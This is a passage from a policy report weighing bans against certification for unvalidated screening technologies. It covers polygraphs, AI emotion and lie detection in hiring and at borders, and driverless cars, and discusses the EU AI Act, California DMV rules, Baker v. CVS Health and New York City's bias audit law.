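The polygraph ban could also have helped Black applicants, if examiners had failed honest Black applicants more often than honest white ones. The National Research Council's evidence on stigmatized groups suggests they might have. Employers may also have lost a little information because of the ban, since no one has shown that polygraph screening was completely useless.

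Wozniak's method could help settle the question. The ban should have changed Black employment most in shops and banks that relied on the polygraph, in states that had allowed its use. Government surveys from those years already record workers' race, industry and state.

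## When a ban does better than certification

Employers lose little when a useless test is banned, but a legislature usually has to decide about a whole class of products without knowing which, if any, work. Certification is supposed to separate the products that work from those that don't. Whether it does better than a ban depends on how many of the products work, how much harm the others do and how well the certifier can tell them apart.

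### A simple model

The model below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let q be the share of systems in a class that work. Allowing a system that works brings a benefit B, and allowing one that does not causes a harm H. The regulator certifies a working system with probability s and a failing one with probability f. Ignoring running costs, the average gain from certification, per system, is

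qsB − (1 − q)fH

A ban brings neither benefit nor harm, so it beats certification when this figure is below zero, which is the same as

s/f < ((1 − q)/q) × (H/B)

The left side measures how well the certifier distinguishes working systems from failing ones. If s/f is 9, a working system is nine times as likely as a failing one to get a certificate. The right side is the threshold this ratio has to exceed. It rises as working systems become rarer and as failures become more harmful.

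Suppose only one system in ten works, and a failing system does five times as much harm as a working one does good. The threshold is then 9 × 5, or 45. A certifier that approves 90 percent of working systems and 10 percent of failing ones has a ratio of 9, well below the threshold. Out of 100 systems, it approves 9 that work and 9 that fail, which together do five times as much harm as good.

Now suppose half the systems work, and a failing system does as much harm as a working one does good. The threshold is then 1, so any certifier that approves working systems more often than failing ones does better than a ban. The table gives the results for 100 systems, with the benefit of one working system counted as 1 point.

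| Rule | q = 0.1, H/B = 5 | q = 0.5, H/B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | −440 | 0 |
| Certification with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 | −36 | +40 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

In the first example, certification prevents more than 90 percent of the net harm and is still worse than a ban. To beat the ban while approving 90 percent of working systems, the certifier would have to approve fewer than 2 percent of failing ones. That would also be hard to show, because the certifier would have to correctly reject all of about 150 systems already known to fail to establish with 95 percent confidence that its error rate was below 2 percent.

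If s equals f, the certificate carries no information, and certification is never the best choice. Certification then allows a random sample of the class, so having no rule is better if the class does more good than harm, and a ban is better if it does more harm. The Darden-Young proposal of 1987, which regulated examiners but not the validity of their methods, probably comes close to this case.

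The model assumes that each system works or fails independently of the others, which is wrong for lie detectors. Nearly all of them rely on the theory that lying produces a measurable reaction, so if that theory is wrong for job applicants, those products all fail. For such a class, q is better understood as the chance that the whole approach works. A regulator would then learn more from one good study of the approach than from examining sellers one by one.

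### What the model leaves out

Enforcing a ban is usually cheaper than running a certification scheme. Inspectors only have to find out whether somebody used the system, while a certifier has to test each system and test it again when the seller changes it. This difference in cost can make a ban the better choice when certification would otherwise have a small advantage. In the second example, a weak certifier with s = 0.6 and f = 0.5 gains only 5 points per 100 systems, so certification isn't worthwhile if testing each system costs more than a twentieth of the benefit of a working one.

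Some people will break the rules under either a ban or certification, but if the same share of forbidden use continues under both, evasion doesn't change which is better. Evasion helps the case for certification only if people break a ban more often than a certification rule. They might, because a ban leaves sellers no legal way to stay in business. In the first example, certification would be slightly better if everybody obeyed it but 9 percent of use continued under a ban.

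Scoring a ban at zero also assumes that users replace the forbidden system with something harmless. After 1988 many employers turned to written honesty tests, which may have rejected more honest people than the polygraph did. A regulator should therefore measure B and H against whatever users would do otherwise. In the first example, the ban still does better than certification unless the replacements for the 18 certified systems do more than 36 points of net harm.

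Representative Jeffords warned in 1987 that federal standards would look like approval and lead to more testing. In the model, extra use of certified systems multiplies gains and losses equally, so it can't change whether a ban beats certification. It can make certification worse than having no rule, but in the first example only if use grows more than twelvefold. A greater danger is that users trust a certified system more. If employers stop checking its results, H rises, which raises the threshold.

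A badly designed ban can lend credibility to a technology too. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, discusses a US senator's fear that governments could use emotion recognition to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. That fear would lead to a ban on using it at protests, which would not cover hiring or criminal investigations and would support the sellers' claim that their products can read emotions. This objection applies much less to a ban based on a technology's lack of validity than to one based on its power.

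Whether the regulator can stop the harm early may matter more than any of this. The model assumes that the regulator decides once. Suppose that a failing system does its harm evenly over ten years, and that the regulator notices after one year and withdraws the certificate. H falls to a tenth of its value, the threshold in the first example drops from 45 to 4.5, and a certifier with a ratio of 9 does better than a ban. This holds only if somebody notices the failure and the harm doesn't all happen at the start. Honest applicants who fail a lie detector test usually can't prove they told the truth, so a regulator might never find out that it had certified a bad test.

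Some objections hold even if the system works. Applicants would still have to prove their innocence and answer questions about their private lives if the lie detector were perfect. If each use does such harm, the regulator should subtract that harm from B and add it to H. In the second example, a harm half the size of B raises the threshold from 1 to 3. If the harm is larger than B, even a perfect certifier does more harm than a ban, and more research on accuracy won't settle whether to ban the use.

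The strongest argument against a ban is that it can stop people from learning whether the technology works. Certification can encourage that learning, because a seller who needs approval has a reason to pay for studies. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) applies this argument to AI, citing the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski. Kapczynski argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs before sale, gave companies a reason to find out.

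The polygraph's history supports only part of this argument. After decades of screening, no known study had tested whether applicants' scores predicted their conduct at work, so a certifier would have had to require one.

### Permanent bans, expiring bans and research exceptions

The 1988 Act has no end date, so anyone with proof that a new lie detector worked on job applicants would have to persuade Congress to change the law. A ban with no end date makes sense if the objection is to interrogating applicants at all, but less sense if the objection is lack of validity, since later research could remove that objection.

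An expiring ban forces the legislature to reconsider it. This suits a technology that is changing quickly, but only if somebody gathers evidence in the meantime. Otherwise, legislators will know no more when the ban expires than when they passed it. An expiry date also gives sellers a deadline to plan their lobbying around, while the people whom the product would misjudge don't know that it would misjudge them, so they can't organize.

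A legislature can also let an agency lift the ban. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to prohibit driverless vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more. In April 2026 it replaced that prohibition with permits, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Makers of heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 test miles in each phase before moving on, ten times the requirement for light vehicles. An agency can make such a change faster than a legislature can, but the industry it regulates may also find the agency easier to influence.

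Research exceptions directly address the loss of evidence that a ban can cause. Sharma describes several such proposals for emotion recognition. In 2019, the AI Now Institute proposed prohibiting it in high-stakes decisions while allowing research to continue. A Brookings Institution paper recommended a ban for federal law enforcement rather than a complete ban, because the technology might still prove valuable. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, by contrast, called for an outright ban.

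The right exception to a ban depends on which kind of study is missing. The 1988 Act lets scientists test volunteers in a laboratory, but those experiments can't show whether a lie detector predicts theft by new employees. To find that out, an employer would have to test applicants and hire them without looking at the results, as in the best studies of written honesty tests. The Act prevents most private employers from running such a study. With an exception for tests whose results are sealed, applicants would still face the questioning, but they wouldn't be wrongly rejected because of the results. Security firms could run the study now because the Act allows them to test some applicants.

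A trial can be worthwhile even when the technology will probably fail. Suppose an approach has a one-in-five chance of working. Using it everywhere brings a benefit of 1 point a year if it works and does 5 points of harm a year if it doesn't. Allowing it everywhere loses 3.8 points a year on average, so without more evidence a ban is clearly right. But a one-year trial with 1 percent of users loses only 0.038 points on average. If the trial reliably shows whether the approach works, it brings an expected gain of 0.2 points in every later year, which a permanent ban without exceptions would give up.

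### Approval before sale and its critics

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that criminal law and lawsuits could not deal with the harms of complex algorithms, partly because both act after the damage is done. Tutt proposed a federal agency, modeled on the FDA, that would sort algorithms into classes and require companies to get its approval before selling products in certain classes. In an earlier blog post with the same title, Tutt (2016) gave self-driving cars as an example of a product whose makers should first prove in trials that it was safe and effective.

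Approval of this kind is certification, so it is only as reliable as the trials behind it. Drug regulators can compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who did not. To test a product that claims to detect dishonesty, researchers must first establish independently who was dishonest, and much of the polygraph research went wrong at this step.

Malgieri and Pasquale go further than Tutt in *From Transparency to Justification* (2022). They note that policymakers tend to presume that a company's AI is legal and investigate only when they suspect wrongdoing. For some systems, they propose the reverse, "unlawfulness by default", under which a developer would have to show before deployment that its system met requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), they argue that rules applied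 after the fact have left many victims of AI with little or no recourse.

This proposal falls between a ban and ordinary certification. If no seller can prove its case, the result is the same as a ban, but a seller with good evidence can win approval without a new law. The appropriateness requirement also lets a regulator refuse even an accurate system if its use is objectionable.

How much this helps depends on how much proof the regulator demands. In the first example, a regulator could set a standard so strict that only half of working systems passed, along with 1 percent of failing ones. The ratio of these pass rates would be 50, just above the threshold of 45, so certification would do slightly better than a ban even for this doubtful class. But the standard would reject half of the good products, and it would lose its advantage if failing systems passed even slightly more often.

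Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that deployed AI systems often don't work, yet policymakers usually go straight to whether a system is ethical or fair and skip whether it brings any benefit. A regulator who makes that mistake may require a hiring tool to reject equal shares of men and women without checking whether it picks better employees, and a tool that picked at random would meet that requirement.

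Sharma takes up an extreme case from their work, which the paper calls "Impossible AI," meaning systems for tasks that no AI could ever do. Common examples are predicting criminality or sexual orientation from a face. In the model, q is zero for these systems, so every certificate is a mistake. Sharma still says the paper does not necessarily favor banning all such systems completely, and that people disagree about what belongs in the category.

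The case for a ban doesn't require proof that a use can never work. Such proof is hard to get, and Sharma reports that many researchers, companies and members of the public see the problems of emotion recognition as "a hurdle, not a wall". But if one system in 100 works and failures do as much harm as successes do good, the threshold is 99, which few certifiers could beat. Legislators who base a ban on the lack of evidence, as the Senate committee did in 1988, also have a reason to change the law if the evidence improves.

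Critics of requiring approval before sale think its supporters underestimate what society loses by waiting. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* presents licensing as part of an "onslaught" of AI regulation that also includes audits, impact statements and wider liability. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a leading AI model could do more harm than delaying a medical treatment, because so many parts of the economy could use the model. It adds that big companies can afford lawyers and long waits, while startups, university laboratories and open-source developers can't.

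In the model, this claim means that B is very large, which can reverse the result. If B in the first example were 50 times larger, the threshold would fall from 45 to 0.9, and even having no rule would be better than a ban. But certification would be better still, because it would block 90 percent of failing systems and only 10 percent of working ones. With that certifier, having no rule is best only if the harm from a failing system is less than about an eightieth of the benefit from a working one.

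Delay and compliance costs make the critics' case stronger than this calculation suggests. A six-month wait removes little of a product's benefit if the product will stay in use for ten years, but it may remove half if a better one replaces it within a year. A large fixed cost can also keep small companies from applying, however good their products are. A ban doesn't favor large companies in this way, since no company may sell the product.

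The critics' argument against bans is strongest for general-purpose systems that are clearly useful. It is much weaker for a product marketed as a lie detector, because banning a test that doesn't work takes away no benefit. The two sides often have different products in mind, so a single rule for all AI would be wrong for many of those products. For frontier models, the choice between a ban and certification also depends on whether evaluations can distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

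### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show how certification can work when people can see the failures. A crash leaves damage and often a police report or an insurance claim, and researchers can compare a company's crash rate with that of human drivers.

California permits driverless cars in stages. Under the April 2026 rules, a company tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to offer a commercial service. A maker of ordinary cars must drive 50,000 test miles in each phase and submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Afterward, the DMV can limit the company's fleet size and restrict where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive.

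The test miles alone are weak evidence. The robotaxi company Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and its own at 0.67. Suppose a regulator, unlike California's, approved every car that completed 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A car as safe as Waymo's would pass about 97 percent of the time, but one that had injury crashes five times as often as human drivers would still pass about 39 percent of the time, so the ratio s/f would be only about 2.5.

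The evidence improves quickly once the cars are in service. Over a million miles, the more dangerous fleet would have about 19 injury crashes, while the safer one would probably have one or none. The regulator can therefore correct a bad decision, but people will have been hurt by then, which is one reason to start with a small fleet.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company calculates that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

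An outside study reached a similar result with older data. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, looked at about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, it found 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than among human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where there was little data.

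The IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company published its driverless mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not how far their cars drive. Even an easily visible failure like a crash is therefore of limited use to a regulator who doesn't know how many miles the cars drove. California's new rules require companies to report miles traveled, an example of certification producing evidence that the market had not.

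Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. The DMV imposed restrictions, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the company also recalled thousands of cars. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides starting in late July.

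The changes did not solve the problem. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On November 11, the DMV barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it again paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

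*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV attached the restriction to Waymo's existing permits. This withdrew permission for freeways only, and Waymo's cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). Later that month, Waymo issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

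Waymo's injury figures compare its cars with human drivers on surface streets, and the human benchmark excludes freeways, so the figures are not evidence against the DMV's complaint. A car can be much safer than a person at city intersections and still fail to recognize a closed freeway lane. Freeway driving is a separate class of deployment and needs its own evidence, just as testing job applicants does.

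Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so many of the recorded miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. Any certificate based on past performance has this problem. Continued reporting reduces it, because a worse version of the software will start to show up in the crash figures, but there is always the least evidence about the newest version.

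Letting the cars return to freeways in July turned out to be a mistake, because the changes had not worked. The DMV acted six days after the Burlingame incident, before anyone was hurt. That was partly luck, because a car that enters a construction zone can kill a worker, which no later restriction can undo. But the DMV could act on near misses as well as crashes. A regulator of lie detection in hiring has no similar evidence, because nobody sees how rejected applicants would have behaved.

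## AI that claims to read emotion, honesty or job fitness

Employers who screen applicants with AI have the same gap in their evidence as those who used the polygraph, because they rarely learn how the people they rejected would have behaved. Vendors sell software that they say can read emotions from a face or voice, detect lies, or predict who will do a job well. The European Union has banned some of these uses and plans to allow others on conditions. In the United States, lawyers have tried to apply old lie detector laws to the software, and New York City requires employers to have it audited.

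### What the software takes in

Most of these systems start with a video or sound recording. Software turns it into measurements, such as how far the eyebrows move, how the pitch of the voice changes or which words the person uses. A model then converts the measurements into a label such as "angry" or a score for something like stress or teamwork.

Developers train the model on labeled recordings, so what it learns depends on where the labels came from. If annotators looked at photographs and wrote down the emotion they saw, the model learns to predict what annotators think. It could agree with them 90 percent of the time and still label people as angry when they are only concentrating. Developers of lie detectors often use recordings of volunteers who lied because researchers told them to. Hiring models may learn from managers' ratings of current employees, which can reflect the managers'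 prejudices as well as the employees' work.

A polygraph examiner compares one person's reactions to different questions. Software that compares a person's face or voice with other people's lacks even that control, so it can mistake someone's usual expression or accent for a sign of emotion.

### Whether faces and bodies reveal emotion

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people often show the same emotion with different expressions, the same expression can accompany different emotions, and these links vary with culture and situation.

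*Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined studies that recorded both what people felt and what their faces did. On average, the full expression that theory predicts for an emotion appeared 13 percent of the time. Counting partial expressions raised the figure to 23 percent. Software that looks for the predicted expression would therefore miss most cases of the emotion.

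Faces do carry some information about what is happening to people. *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used machine learning to analyze 6 million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to appear in particular situations, and about 70 percent of this pattern held across 12 regions of the world. But the researchers did not know what the people in the videos felt, and a pattern across millions of videos doesn't show that software can tell what one applicant feels.

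Measuring the body directly is also an unreliable way to identify emotion. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 studies of heart rate, sweating and similar responses and found no distinctive bodily pattern for any emotion. The polygraph has the same difficulty because lying has no distinctive bodily pattern either.

The errors may also fall more heavily on some groups. *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) tested two commercial systems on photographs of professional basketball players. One rated Black players as angrier than white players who smiled just as much. The other, sold by Microsoft, rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. In 2022 Microsoft announced it would withdraw its emotion-reading feature from general sale.

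### Lie detection by voice and video

*Voice Stress Analysis* (Damphousse, 2008) describes a rare field test in which the truth could be checked independently. Researchers asked more than 300 people in an Oklahoma jail about their recent drug use, then compared the answers with urine tests. Two voice stress programs caught about 15 percent of those who lied and wrongly flagged about 8.5 percent of those who told the truth. The people tested lied less than arrestees in an earlier study without the software, so the software may have deterred lying even though it rarely detected it.

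General-purpose AI models have not always done better. In *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (2025), Markowitz and Levine had AI models judge recordings of people who were lying or telling the truth. In short interrogations, the models identified 86 percent of lies but only 20 percent of truthful statements. A seller could advertise the 86 percent figure, but the models reached it by labeling most statements as lies. If half the statements were lies, the models would be right about 53 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but they can't recover information that the recordings don't contain.

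Governments have also tested lie detection on travelers. From 2016 to 2019 the EU spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project with pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Travelers answered questions from an animated border guard while software looked for tiny facial movements that supposedly accompany lying. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment in which about 30 participants answered questions about a suitcase they had packed, some truthfully and some not. The software was right about three-quarters of the time.

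With so few participants, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 87 percent. The participants were also only acting. Even if the system were 75 percent accurate on real travelers, most of the people it flagged would be honest, because so few travelers are hiding something serious. Among 100,000 travelers, of whom 100 were hiding something serious, it would flag 75 of the 100 along with about 25,000 honest people.

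A journalist for The Intercept tried iBorderCtrl in 2019 at the border between Serbia and Hungary. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system labeled four of her answers as lies. One case can't establish an error rate, but outsiders had little other evidence. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued to see the project's documents, but EU courts allowed the agency in charge to withhold many of them to protect the developers' commercial interests.

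Researchers at the University of Arizona developed a similar system called AVATAR. A traveler stands at a kiosk and answers questions from a face on a screen while sensors record the person's eyes, voice and movements. One of its developers, Aaron Elkins, told CNBC in 2018 that its accuracy was usually 60 to 75 percent and sometimes reached 80 percent. In the example above, even 80 percent accuracy would mean flagging about 250 honest travelers for each guilty one.

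### Scoring applicants

Judging job fitness means predicting later performance rather than detecting a momentary state that the applicant might reveal. A developer of hiring software would therefore need to compare applicants' scores with how well they worked after being hired.

Simple tests have shown that some products respond to irrelevant details. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a reporter answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for her English. In 2021 the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software that inferred personality from video. An actress's scores changed when she put on glasses or a headscarf, and adding a bookshelf to the background also changed the scores. Such tests don't show how often a product picks the wrong person, but a valid measure of personality should not depend on what someone wears or what is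 behind them.

### The EU's ban

The EU's 2024 AI Act treats the same software differently depending on where people use it. Article 5(1)(f) forbids selling or using AI to infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this ban, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out.

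The reasons for the ban resemble those for the 1988 Act. The AI Act's introduction cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition and lists the same weaknesses that Barrett's review does. It adds that the technology is intrusive and can lead to discrimination, and that workers and students are in a weak position to refuse it.

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explains that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which includes faces, voices, posture, heartbeats and typing patterns. Software infers an emotion if it classifies a newsreader as happy, but not if it only detects that she is smiling. Pain and fatigue are physical states rather than emotions, so an employer may use AI to warn a driver who is getting tired.

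The Commission reads "workplace" broadly enough to include hiring and probation. A call center may track anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'. A university may use eye tracking to catch cheating in an online exam, but it may not also measure the students' anxiety.

Under the guidelines, the medical and safety exceptions are narrow. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the exception to catch thieves. General monitoring of stress does not qualify either. The EU's ban therefore has no equivalent of the 1988 Act's exemption for investigating a specific loss.

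| Use | Treatment under the AI Act | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the emotions of staff, applicants or students from faces or voices | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions | February 2025 |
| Reading customers' emotions from faces or voices | High-risk: allowed on conditions | December 2027 |
| AI polygraphs used by police or migration authorities | High-risk: allowed on conditions, if other laws permit them | December 2027 |
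| Scoring applicants without inferring emotion | High-risk: allowed on conditions | December 2027 |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue | Not emotion recognition | – |

### The EU's conditions for high-risk uses

The EU plans to certify the uses it calls high-risk. A developer will have to manage risks, check training data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and state how accurate the system is. These conditions go further than the 1988 Act's rules for polygraph examiners, because they concern the system itself. But the AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no minimum. It also lets developers of AI polygraphs assess their own compliance without an outside inspector.

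A developer who believes its lie detector works could therefore approve it based on a small experiment with volunteers. How strict the scheme is will depend on the technical standards and on whether authorities challenge weak evidence.

The scientific objections to reading emotions apply to travelers as much as to employees. The Commission says the ban covers work and education because of the imbalance of power there, but an asylum seeker facing a border guard has even less power than a job applicant facing an employer. As with the 1988 Act, lawmakers restricted others more tightly than they restricted the government.

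These conditions do not yet apply. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments in force by late July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and migration. Until then, a police force that buys an AI polygraph must obey data protection and other laws, but not the AI Act's high-risk rules. The EU did not postpone a lighter duty, so since August 2026 organizations that use emotion recognition have generally had to tell the people exposed to it, except in some criminal investigations.

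The ban has applied since February 2025, and national authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### The first enforcement

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has issued one of the first decisions to cite the ban. It concerned Myndoor, a small company near Milan that sells a plug-in for Slack and Microsoft Teams. Employees can choose to have the plug-in's AI analyze their messages for signs of stress. Employers could receive a weekly report of the combined results if at least ten employees used the plug-in, according to PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026).

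The Garante (2026) opened its investigation after press reports and inspected the company in June 2025. Only one employer had ever received a report, and that employer could not have identified individual employees from it. The authority therefore closed the case without establishing a violation (Digital Policy Alert, *Italian Data Protection Authority closed investigation into Myndoor*, 2026). It imposed no fine, but in May 2026 it warned the company that giving such reports to employers would probably break the law, and told it to make sure that employers could not access the information.

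The case is a weak test of the AI Act. Myndoor analyzed written text, which the Commission does not count as biometric data, so the ban may not have covered the product. The formal warning was based on data protection law. Hungary's data protection authority had already used that law in 2022, before the AI Act existed, to fine Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) for using AI to analyze emotions in customer calls.

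### Objections to the ban

One objection is that the ban blocks useful products that carry little risk. The Commission says, for example, that a company may not use AI to read the mood of a video meeting, even to prevent conflicts. Such a tool might help some people, particularly those who have trouble reading faces.

The exceptions allow some of these uses. A call center may use emotion recognition to train its staff if managers don't see the results and the results can't affect anyone's job. Medical uses can also continue. Banning the other uses is a loss only if the products work, and for most workplace products nobody has shown that they do. Still, a better-designed ban could let employees use a tool privately if the employer's only benefit is that they are calmer.

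The boundaries are also unclear. Stress can be an emotion or a physical state, and a seller might describe the same output as "engagement". The Commission says in its guidelines that relabeling an emotion as an attitude does not avoid the ban. It also says that the ban covers inferred intentions, but the Future of Privacy Forum's article *Red Lines under EU AI Act* interprets it as excluding them. This disagreement matters for lie detectors because an intention to deceive is not obviously an emotion. The guidelines can't settle the question because they are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the law, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* explains.

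Certification would not remove these problems, because officials would still have to decide which products needed a certificate. But a mistake about the boundary is more serious under a ban, where a company on the wrong side loses its product and risks a large fine.

The third common objection is that a ban stops research. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research, so laboratories can still study emotion. But the exemption does not cover testing a commercial product in real workplaces. An employer who scored applicants' emotions, sealed the scores and later compared them with job performance would probably break the law. The 1988 Act prevents the same missing study for polygraphs. Companies could still run the emotion study outside the EU, and European lawmakers could allow it with a narrow exception for sealed results.

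### Baker v. CVS Health

The United States has no national ban on emotion recognition at work, but some of its lie detector laws may cover it. One of the broadest, in Massachusetts, bars employers from using a polygraph, written exam or any other test to detect deception or assess honesty, according to JD Supra's *Compliance Check*. Employers must also include a notice of this rule in every job application.

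In January 2021 Brendan Baker applied for a supply chain job with the pharmacy chain CVS and took a recorded video interview through HireVue. The questions included "What does integrity mean to you?" Another company, Affectiva, then used AI to analyze applicants' expressions, eye contact and voices, and HireVue turned the results into an "employability score", according to HRMorning's *AI in HR*. CVS did not hire him. In his *Second Amended Complaint*, Baker said he would have refused the interview if he had known it was a lie detector test.

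HireVue announced the same month that it had stopped analyzing applicants' faces because analyzing their words had become nearly as useful on its own. This suggests that the most controversial part of the product had added very little, though it does not show that the remaining scores were valid.

In February 2024 Judge Patti Saris refused to dismiss Baker's claim that CVS had failed to give the required notice, as New England Biz Law Update (2024) reports. CVS had argued that applicants could not sue over a missing notice and that Baker had suffered no real injury. The case settled in July 2024, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024), so no court reached a final decision on whether the interview was a lie detector test.

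Within two months of the settlement, Baker's lawyers sued two more retailers over missing notices. Morgan Lewis' *Class Action Litigation over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025) advised employers to check their application forms and screening methods. Suits over a missing notice are easier to win because the applicant doesn't have to prove what the software measures. A federal court dismissed a similar case about AI video interviews, Saint Cyr v. JPMorgan Chase, but Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal* warned employers not to treat the dismissal as general permission.

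### Whether the 1988 Act covers AI

Baker relied on state law, so his case did not test whether AI interview software is a "similar device" under the 1988 Act. Hinkle's argument that the Act already covers AI interviews is strongest for software that judges an applicant's truthfulness from tone of voice, because the Act names voice stress analyzers, which do the same. Running on an ordinary computer should not exempt such software, since the Act includes electrical devices.

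The argument for applying the 1988 Act is weaker for software that analyzes only the applicant's words, because the Labor Department's rules exclude written and oral honesty tests. It is weakest for a product that scores enthusiasm or teamwork but not honesty. A seller could therefore avoid the Act by dropping the "integrity" score, even if the software used the same unproven method for its other scores. The EU's ban covers such a product if it infers emotions. But a lie detector that inferred neither emotions nor intentions might fall outside the EU's ban and still violate the 1988 Act.

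### New York City's bias audits

New York City chose a form of certification for hiring software. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, lets employers use certain automated tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, or scores above the median, and divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a low one doesn't prevent the employer from using the tool.

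Few employers appear to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely determine a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell whether an employer is hiding an audit or doesn't need one, and an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

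In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the state's auditors found 17 at the same companies, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The department also handled complaints inconsistently and reviewed the bias audits poorly, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department agreed to most of the recommended changes.

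Even with better enforcement, these audits would not test validity, because the auditor does not compare a tool's scores with anyone's job performance. If 500 men and 500 women apply and a tool recommends 200 of each, the ratio of their selection rates is a perfect 1.0, whether the tool picked the best 200 from each group or the worst 200. The audits also cover only race, ethnicity and sex, so software that misreads people with a speech impairment or a partly paralyzed face could still pass.

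A good ratio may even spare an employer from having to show that its tool works. Under federal discrimination law, an employer generally has to prove that a hiring test is related to the job only after someone shows that the test puts a protected group at a disadvantage. If a tool rejects every group at the same rate, nobody can use this rule to make the employer justify it, even if the tool rejects people for no good reason.

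The audits can still detect discrimination, so a city that wants to reduce it has good reason to require them. But they share a weakness with the 1987 proposal for polygraph standards when used to certify that hiring software works, because products that don't predict performance could pass as often as products that do.

### New American rules in 2026

California's governor signed AB 1883 on September 30, 2026. It is one of several laws on AI at work described in the governor's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The law bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). It should take effect on January 1, 2027.

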